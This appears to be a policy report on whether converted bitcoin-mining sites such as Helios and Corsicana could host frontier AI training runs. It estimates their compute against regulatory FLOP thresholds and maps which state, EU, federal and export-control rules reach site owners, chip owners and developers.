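Training runs of 10^26 FLOP are also becoming common. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above that level, and Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Helios could therefore have hosted the largest known training run of 2025, but it is probably too small to complete a run the size of the leading developers' newest ones in three months.

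### Turning thresholds into chips and megawatts

Laws in Europe and the United States use thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, respectively, to decide which developers have extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also set a reporting threshold for clusters at a peak of 10^20 operations per second. Working backwards through the formula gives the site size needed to reach these figures.

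The table assumes that training runs use 35% of the chips' peak computing performance. It shows IT capacity at two ratios of chips to power, the one Epoch AI estimates for Helios and the one in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), which lists 253,000 H100-equivalents on 262 MW. The last column shows the capacity for a site filled with actual H100s.

| Target | H100-equivalents | Helios's ratio | Denton's ratio | Actual H100s |
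|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,700 | 3 MW | 4 MW | 5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 37,000 | 31 MW | 38 MW | 47 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (Grok 4) | 186,000 | 153 MW | 192 MW | 236 MW |
| Cluster with a 16-bit peak of 10^20 FLOP per second | 101,000 | 83 MW | 105 MW | 129 MW |

Epoch AI believes Helios and Denton use the same type of chip, so the difference between them may come mostly from how Epoch estimates chips and power at each site. If the cluster threshold counted 8-bit operations, a site would need only half as many chips to cross it, or about 42 MW at Helios's ratio of power to chips.

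A developer can also reach a FLOP threshold with a smaller cluster by running it for longer. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in nine months takes about 12,000 H100-equivalents and 10 MW. IREN's Horizon 1 hall has about five times that much power, at 50 MW. Data Center Map's *IREN Horizon 1* lists Nvidia GB300 systems there. At the number of H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI gives for similar systems at Colossus 2, the hall would have about 55,000 H100-equivalents and could do 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

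Newer chips will lower the megawatt figures further. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) projected in July that a fourth building at TeraWulf's New York site would add almost 400,000 H100-equivalents on 168 MW, probably using Google's TPU chips. That is nearly twice the computing power per megawatt of Helios, and would allow a 16 MW hall to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The projection is uncertain, since Epoch AI's data from June gave the whole site only about half as much computing power at the same stage. A rule based on megawatts would need regular revision as chips improve.

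### Former mines and the largest data centers

The largest data centers are much bigger than the converted mining sites already in operation. In its late-November 2026 update, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first for both power and computing. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had placed it second for power, at 946 MW. The table applies the 90-day, 35% calculation to each site. The figures for Riot and Hut 8 assume the same ratio as Helios, and neither campus was running any AI capacity at the start of December.

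| Site | IT capacity | H100-equivalents | 90-day run, FLOP | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 4.0 × 10^27 | Estimated running, November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 | Estimated running, November 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Amazon for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 | Estimated running, November 2026 |
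| Denton, Core Scientific | 262 MW | 253,000 | 6.8 × 10^26 | Estimated running, August 2026 |
| Helios, Galaxy | 132 MW | 160,000 | 4.3 × 10^26 | Expected running from August 30, 2026 |
| Lake Mariner, TeraWulf | 100 MW | 130,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Estimated running, July 2026 |
| Corsicana, Riot | 910 MW | About 1,100,000 | 3.0 × 10^27 | Contracted; first pads due September 2027 |
| Beacon Point, Hut 8 | 704 MW | About 850,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 | Contracted; first hall due in the third quarter of 2027 |

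Denton has about one-sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2, and Helios has about one-ninth. Corsicana would rank second if it were full today, but the leading sites should be larger by the time its tenant can fill it. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if growth continued.

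Helios is also due to expand. Epoch AI estimates that it will reach 528 MW and 638,000 H100-equivalents by January 2029, which would quadruple its computing power in a little over two years. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would become more than 25 times larger over the same period.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all the chips at a site as one machine. This requires a fast network, because the chips usually have to exchange results every few seconds. According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, network congestion can make a job two to three times slower when it is scattered at random across a cluster of only 512 GPUs. Dividing a model into stages on different chips also leaves some of them idle at the start and end of each step. The guide puts this loss at 15–25% for a four-stage model.

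Helios has an advantage because all its estimated chips are in one building. Denton's are spread over seven, and Epoch AI notes that the buildings in its database may not share a network. Lake Mariner had two tenants in July, so neither could use all of its 130,000 H100-equivalents. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, leased the first two buildings, and Fluidstack leased the third, probably for Anthropic. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Core42 could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and Fluidstack's customer about 1.6 × 10^26. Refitted air-cooled halls have smaller groups of closely linked GPUs, which would probably lower the fraction of peak performance the chips reach.

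Failures are routine in a cluster of this size. Helios's 160,000 H100-equivalents are about 64,000 to 70,000 physical chips. If each chip failed once every five years on average, at least 35 would fail on a typical day. The operator needs spare machines, software that finds faults quickly, and storage fast enough to save the run's progress often. A saved copy of a model with two trillion parameters, including the working values needed for training, can exceed 20 terabytes. In the Beam run, slow periods after restarts cut the average speed by about one-seventh.

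The developer also needs enough data. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run of 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP would suit a model with about 1.9 trillion parameters and 38 trillion tokens of text. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Collecting and filtering that much text is a large project, and a site owner has no particular advantage in it.

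Cloud operators differ in how well they run clusters. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, compared GPU clouds and gave only CoreWeave its top rating, with Fluidstack in the next tier. This is evidence that some tenants of former mines can keep a large cluster working. Training a frontier model also takes other skills, such as choosing the model's design, testing it at small scale and recognizing when a run is going wrong.

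Developers use many of the same chips for inference, or running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for inference and half for research and development. If CoreWeave's customer used half of Helios for inference, the 90-day training run would use only about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer therefore needs several times as much computing as its largest training run uses.

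### Combining several sites

Converted miners tend to own many medium-sized sites far apart, so whether they can host frontier training depends partly on whether one training run can span several sites. By Epoch AI's estimates, CoreWeave's chips at Denton, Helios and Marble (North Carolina) add up to about 490,000 H100-equivalents. If they could work together without losing efficiency, they could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times as much as Helios alone.

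Training one model across distant sites is difficult because the sites ordinarily have to exchange corrections to the model at every training step. If two sites each hold a copy of a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, a full set of 16-bit corrections is about 3.8 terabytes, which would take about an hour and 40 minutes to send over a link of 5 gigabits per second. Much faster fiber links between campuses can reduce the wait, but they are expensive.

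The alternative is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their accumulated changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Google in which the sites don't wait for each other, so a failure at one doesn't have to stop the others. Google DeepMind announced this version in April 2026 and reported using it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

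That result shows that distant sites can train one model over modest connections, but at a far smaller scale than the Helios run. Even with 10 trillion tokens, training a 12-billion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1/600 of the compute for the Helios run. The copies of the model may also diverge between exchanges, and a method that works for a small model can lose efficiency or quality with a much larger one.

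Leading developers have combined clusters to train larger models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained across multiple clusters. Those clusters may have been much closer together or had better links than a miner's sites. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about one-seventh of its estimate for Grok-3, which came out in the same month. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier.

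Chips spread across several sites should therefore count for less than the same number on a single campus, though how much less is unclear. If low-communication training proves efficient at 10^26 FLOP and above, a regulator who looked only at the largest single site would miss some clusters capable of training at that scale.

### From a capable site to a capable company

Helios is large enough to train a frontier model, but Galaxy owns none of the chips there, and CoreWeave rents them out to customers. Epoch AI names OpenAI as the user on its page for the site, marking this as speculative, but lists Microsoft in its June data. Both companies have researchers who could conduct a frontier training run, and both already have far more computing power elsewhere.

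Another company may train models even at a data center that a leading developer owns. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Its median estimates of the computing used by five leading developers at the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. Helios would supply about a quarter of the lowest estimate.

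Among the converted miners, IREN comes closest to having the hardware to train a frontier model itself. If the roughly 74,000 GPUs it plans outside its Microsoft contract are all Nvidia Blackwells, they would equal about 170,000 H100s, slightly more than Helios. But the GPUs are split among distant sites, and customers have already reserved many of them. IREN would also have to hire a research team, gather the data and give up the rental income.

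A developer that already has a team could rent the chips. The 80 million H100-hours needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million at the $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4, not counting experiments or failed attempts. That is far less than the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first phase of Helios. A well-funded company that isn't among the leading developers could therefore do such a run at a former mine without owning the site or the chips.

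## Checking which laws reach the site owner, chip owner and user

If a startup rented enough chips at a former mine for a 10^26 FLOP training run, several sets of rules would be relevant. One group of laws covers training a very large model. Other rules, some of which never took effect, cover holding a large cluster, renting out computing, exporting chips or connecting a building to the grid. Galaxy, CoreWeave and CoreWeave's customer divide these activities among them at Helios.

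### Training a frontier model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the definitions that New York and Illinois later copied. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law in a public database of AI laws. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing on it.

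These definitions do not depend on who owns the chips or the building. If Anthropic is the tenant at Corsicana, as the evidence suggests, and trains a frontier model there, it will have the same duties as if it had used Amazon's data center at New Carlisle. Riot, which supplies land and power, will have none of these duties.

The words "initiated the training" cover a developer that rents a cluster and has a contractor or cloud company run the job. They leave a little doubt about whether the contractor is covered too. In a managed service, IREN's staff might run the scheduler for months while a customer's model trains on IREN's GPUs. The definition most naturally means that the customer trained the model, since it chose the design and data and started the job, but it doesn't expressly exclude the company that operates the hardware.

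The 10^26 operations include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer could therefore cross the threshold in a refitted mining hall by continuing to train a model it had begun elsewhere. A company that makes small changes to someone else's model does not seem to be a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, that much computing.

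SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The release report doesn't have to include the data center's name or location, so SB 53 would reveal little about which models developers train at former mines.

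New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's online statute book (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending bill, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), repeats California's definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State."

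That clause makes the location of a converted mine legally relevant. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site is in New York, so a developer that trained a frontier model there would be developing it at least partly in the state, even if it had no office or customers in the state. TeraWulf would still have no duty as the landlord.

Illinois passed the third law of this kind, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on the same day as New York's. The Illinois law mainly adds a yearly independent audit of the largest developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

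Most of the biggest converted sites are in Texas, which has no comparable law. Its AI statute, also in force since January 2026, covers harmful uses of AI and sets no duties for large training runs. A developer that trains in Texas and sells its model in California has to comply with SB 53. It is much less certain whether California could enforce the law against a company that trained in Texas and did no business in California.

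### How a revenue floor can exempt a new entrant

The heavier duties in all three states apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. In California and New York, it must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

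Summaries of these laws can obscure which developers a requirement covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), for example, lists catastrophic-risk assessments among the contents of the reports that all frontier developers must publish. The statute puts that requirement in a separate paragraph that applies only to large developers.

The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that hid a serious incident would be breaking the law in both states but could not be fined under these clauses.

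A startup that has raised $1 billion from investors and sold nothing could rent the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP for about $160 million. The run would make it a frontier developer, but not a large one, because investors' money isn't revenue. A hyperscaler could own part of the startup without changing this, because an affiliate's revenue counts only if one company controls the other or both are under common control.

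New York's original test would have treated this startup as large because it covered any company that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers replaced that test with California's revenue floor, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. California had also loosened SB 53 while it was still a bill. To meet opponents' concerns, the bill's author raised the floor from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*.

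SB 53 spares smaller firms to avoid burdening companies "behind the frontier", according to the findings at the start of the law. That aim is sensible, and the revenue floor probably achieves it for most small companies. But revenue is a poor sign of how advanced a company's models are, because a developer can spend heavily on training for a year or two before it has anything to sell. The legislature left itself a way to correct this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, including whether "large" still covers "well-resourced frontier developers".

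The $500 million revenue floor would help an established converted miner much less than a startup, because revenue from mining and rent also counts. IREN took in about $366 million from mining and AI in the two quarters to September 2026, so it should pass $500 million for the year. If it trained its own frontier model in 2027, it would have the full set of duties from the beginning.

### Europe and the voluntary American schemes

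The EU AI Act has no such revenue floor. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Each provider must keep technical documentation, including the computing and energy used in training, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

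The startup would have all these duties once it offered its model in Europe, even if it had trained the model in Texas and had no revenue. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the startup could be fined even with no sales. The Act wouldn't cover a model that it kept for its own research and never placed on the European market. The landlord and the chip owner have no duties under these provisions unless they become providers themselves.

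The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2, 2026, created a review that developers can choose to enter before releasing a covered frontier model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). It is hard to tell whom the review would cover in practice. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the president to publish the framework behind it.

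Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no one can enforce the accord in court. No converted miner or neocloud signed it. The accord reaches some former mines indirectly, because Anthropic is the known or probable user of several, but it places no obligation on a startup that rents a neighboring hall.

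### Holding a large cluster

As of December 2026, no US law appears to require a company to report a large AI cluster simply because it has one. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect such reports from anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess" a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to include the cluster's location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to machines in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

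President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The three state laws use the same 10^26-operation figure that the order set for reporting models, but none has a threshold for clusters.

Commerce had proposed a permanent version in September 2024. It would have required quarterly reports from American companies, and anyone else located in the United States, that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Those acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a large cluster would also have had to report. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 peak operations per second but raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to report. It doesn't appear to have issued a final rule, and the order behind the proposal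 has been revoked. But the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could revive it without a new statute.

If it did, whether a site owner had to report would depend on the meaning of "possess", which the 2023 order didn't define. In ordinary legal usage, a person possesses a thing if they physically control it and intend to exercise that control, whether or not they own it.

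On this reading, Riot wouldn't possess the cluster at Corsicana. The tenant will install the machines, control access to them and remove them when it leaves, and being able to cut the power doesn't give Riot control of the machines. Core Scientific's case is less clear, because it may run the buildings and their security under contracts with CoreWeave that one account describes as licenses. But CoreWeave owns the racks and operates the computers in them, so it is still more naturally seen as the one possessing the cluster.

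The order defined a cluster as a set of machines. Constructing a building for machines isn't the same as "developing" them, even if the site owner builds the hall around a particular system's power and cooling needs. A lawyer could argue that a landlord that also installs the racks and cables is developing the cluster.

More than one company would have to report some clusters. If a financing company buys the TPUs for River Bend, it will have acquired a cluster, while Fluidstack may possess it as the operator. Anthropic, the compute user, could rent every chip without having custody of any, so it might have nothing to report about the machines. It would still have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations under the 2024 proposal.

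Helios has an estimated 160,000 H100-equivalents, well above the cluster threshold of roughly 101,000, so CoreWeave would probably have had to report it. IREN's Horizon 1, with about 55,000, would fall short by itself. Four similar halls would have about 220,000, enough to require a report if IREN connected them with fast enough links. A duty to report clusters would therefore apply directly to at least one converted miner, while the developer laws apply directly to a miner only if it trains a model.

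### Renting out computing

In January 2024, Commerce also proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", where customers rent basic computing to run their own software. A provider would have had to identify the foreign person behind an account, including its real owners, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

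The definition came from a 2021 executive order and required the service to provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". It expressly included bare-metal servers and managed services. IREN and CoreWeave would both have met it whenever they rented GPUs to foreign customers, no matter how little of the customers' work they could see.

Plain colocation almost certainly falls outside the definition. Core Scientific supplies space, power and cooling to CoreWeave, and CoreWeave's own machines do the processing. A site owner that also sold network services would have a weaker case for being excluded, since the definition lists "networks", but an ordinary fiber connection into the building doesn't let the tenant run software.

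If TeraWulf owned GPUs at a site like Lake Mariner and rented them to a foreign company, the proposal would have required it to check the company's identity. The proposal would have required nothing of TeraWulf when it leases a whole building to Core42, which belongs to an Emirati group and brings its own chips. The duty to identify customers could then fall on Core42, if it rented the chips out through an American company.

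Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized this rule either. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on AI training but did not affect the separate 2021 order on identifying customers. Even a final rule would have done little to identify the unnamed tenants at converted mines, because the proposal concerned foreign customers and the leading candidates are American companies.

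### Exporting chips, or keeping them in Texas

Export controls now place some limits on renting out computing power, at least abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centers.

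Under the rule, suppliers need a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750, citing TechCrunch. That many chips would need only about one megawatt of IT capacity, so the export threshold is more than 100 times lower than the cluster threshold in Biden's order.

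It isn't entirely settled whether the rule covers chips inside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the control covers data centers "anywhere in the world", but also that it deals with "foreign data centers". The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to data centers "in third countries".

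The general export regulations favor the narrower reading. They apply to goods that leave the United States, move from one foreign country to another, or pass to a new user or use within a foreign country. A GPU that Nvidia sells to IREN for its campus in Childress meets none of these conditions, even if a Chinese company later rents time on it. American companies must still avoid supporting foreign weapons programs or military intelligence, wherever the chips are. But a landlord or chip owner in Texas probably needs no license under the new rule, and BIS could remove the doubt by publishing guidance.

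IREN's Prince George and Mackenzie sites in British Columbia, however, are foreign data centers for export purposes, so IREN would need authorization to rent computing above the threshold there to a company based in China. This requirement can apply after the chips are installed, because the rule also covers a change in how a data center uses them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

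Site owners abroad face the same question as under a cluster rule, which is whether they possess the hardware. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule imposes obligations on suppliers and on companies that possess the hardware after export, such as data center operators. A landlord that doesn't operate the computers has a good argument that it doesn't possess them.

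The rule's legal basis may not be secure. As WilmerHale notes, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the export regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). These positions are hard to reconcile, and a company facing a penalty for older rentals would have an obvious argument in court. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

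Congress is considering further controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort, backed by House leaders of both parties, to add several chip bills to the annual defense bill. One bill, the Chip Security Act, would require controlled chips to have a location-verification feature before they are exported. The requirement wouldn't apply to a chip that stays in Texas, though Nvidia might put the feature in every chip it makes rather than build two versions.

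The updated AI OVERWATCH Act could matter more to American sites. According to Lau and colleagues, it would indefinitely bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If the ban on remote access covered chips in any location, IREN and CoreWeave would have to screen customers in the United States too. Lawmakers were still circulating revised language at the start of December, so the effect depends on the final wording.

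### Connecting a site to the grid

Grid-connection rules apply most directly to the site owner, but they are about electricity. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires a company that wants a new connection of 75 MW or more to tell its utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state and to describe its backup generators. The audit that Governor Abbott ordered in August 2026 extended to who owns and controls each project waiting to connect, but not to which model developer would use the chips.

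Another Texas law, Senate Bill 1929 (2023), requires bitcoin mines that draw more than 75 MW and can interrupt a substantial part of their load to register with the Public Utility Commission and give their location, ownership and expected demand. A site that replaces all its ASICs with GPUs is no longer mining, so it would seem to drop off the register. If the conversion also needs no new connection request, the state could end up knowing less about the site than before.

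Federal proposals on data centers have similar limits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, a bill that would make data centers disclose their emissions, energy use and water use. The disclosures would help outsiders estimate how large a cluster a former mine could hold, but would not identify who was training models on it.

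### Bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the new members don't take their seats until January. Any bill not passed by then will lapse. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects the new majority to pursue safety rules for frontier models, but notes that President Trump can veto bills and that most still need 60 votes in the Senate. It calls a federal law overriding the state AI laws "far less likely" than before. The duties in California, New York and Illinois will therefore probably remain the main American rules for a developer at a converted mine.

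The bill with the broadest support is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could also suspend a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring describe this power as applying to the developer. If a developer refused to stop a run at Corsicana, officials might want to order Riot to cut the power, but it isn't clear that the bill would let them.

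Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from adding new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now preparing a version that, according to her November 19 outline, would instead preserve state laws that give more protection. She hadn't released the text by November 26, so its definitions could still change.

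Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a gap much like the one in the state laws. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But it would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and that earned the operator offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year.

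A startup that spent $160 million on a run at Helios would meet the first test but fail the second, because a new model has no earnings from the previous year. This exemption may be wider than the one in the state laws. Lieu's bill counts revenue from the system itself, so a large company's newest model could also be exempt, unless the department treated it as a version of an older one. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, not models it uses internally.

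The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would reach much further. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that it would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running. If that is the only test, the bill would cover the startup whatever its revenue, and a single 50 MW hall like Horizon 1 could host a training run above the threshold. The bill is also much less likely to become law while Trump is president.

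### The rules by role

The matrix shows the legal position at the start of December 2026. A company with two roles, such as IREN, has the duties in both columns.

| Type of rule | Site owner | Chip owner | Compute user |
|---|---|---|---|
| State developer laws (California in force; New York and Illinois from January 1, 2027) | No duty | No duty unless it trains the model | Settled law above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
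| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No duty | No duty unless it is the provider | Settled law for providers on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP |
| White House accord and federal prerelease review | No duty | No duty | No duty; voluntary |
| Federal bills on frontier developers | No duty in the published accounts | No duty in the published accounts, unless it is also the developer or operator | Proposal |
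| Cluster reporting (order revoked; 2024 proposal never finalized) | No duty; the proposal probably excluded landlords | No duty; the proposal would have applied | No duty; the proposal would have covered large training runs |
| Customer identification (2024 proposal, apparently never finalized) | No duty; colocation almost certainly outside | No duty; the proposal would have applied to rentals to foreign customers | No duty; foreign customers would have had to identify themselves |
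| Export controls, chips abroad | Settled law if it operates the chips; unclear for a pure landlord | Settled law, under an interim rule | No licensing duty as a customer, but the supplier may need a license to serve it |
| Export controls, chips in the United States | Probably no duty | Probably no duty under the new rule | Probably no duty under the new rule |
| Bills on chip location and remote access | No duty unless it supplies the chips or access to them | Proposal; effect on chips in the United States unclear | Proposal; could lose access if based in China |
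| Texas grid rules | Settled law for new large connections and large mines | No duty unless it holds the connection | No duty unless it holds the connection |
| Federal bill on data-center disclosure | Proposal | No duty unless it runs the data center | No duty unless it runs the data center |

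## Estimating what a rule limited to the largest firms would miss

Existing law places most duties on whoever trains a model, and the heaviest apply only to large companies. A targeted rule would be narrower still, applying only to hyperscalers and leading AI developers. How much it would miss depends on how much computing power other companies control and how much of that power a single user could use at one site.

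### How concentrated ownership is

The main argument for a targeted rule is that very few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies already have large compliance departments, and a regulator can get to know five companies well. If their share kept rising, the rule would cover more hardware each year without being amended.

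Chip makers don't publish lists of their customers, so Epoch AI has to estimate who owns the chips. It uses revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips each maker has sold, then divides them among the owners. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among the five hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon.

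That last step matters because the five companies own only about 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips. Including their own chips raises their share to 71%, but Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, which will make it less safe to assume that Google owns them all.

Epoch AI can test its method on CoreWeave, which publishes its power capacity. The estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The hyperscaler shares are harder to test because Nvidia has sometimes counted Meta among its largest customers and sometimes left it out, and because Epoch AI has little recent analyst coverage to use. The rise in concentration may have stopped, since Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

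Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining 29%, held by companies outside the top five, comes to about 5.8 million. SpaceXAI had about 550,000 of these and CoreWeave about 852,000. That leaves some 4.4 million, part of which belongs to Chinese companies. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest. It thinks the most important group is probably neoclouds, followed by government-backed projects outside the United States, companies that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. There are at least dozens of neoclouds.

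In principle, 4.4 million H100-equivalents could make up about 120 clusters of 37,000, the size needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The real number of clusters must be much lower, because many of these chips are in smaller groups. Converted miners own very little of this hardware. IREN, the only one with a large fleet, was operating roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents or fewer in September 2026.

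### Why shares by owner, user and site differ

Ownership figures can be misleading. Microsoft has rented Horizon 1, a hall at IREN's Childress campus. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the company that rents them out, so the hall would count as "other" even though a hyperscaler controls its use. At Denton, Core Scientific hosts a quarter of a million H100-equivalents and owns none of them.

The industry looks less concentrated when measured by use. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Between 12 and 16 million were operating worldwide then, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so the five developers used roughly 38% to 51%. Epoch AI concluded in its May analysis that the share was probably under half. Google and Meta use many of their own chips to recommend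 videos and advertisements, and Google also rents chips to other companies.

A rule for developers would cover less hardware than a rule for hyperscalers, but probably more frontier training. No good estimate exists of each site owner's share of the hardware. Epoch AI's database of large data centers covers less than half of the world's estimated AI computing power.

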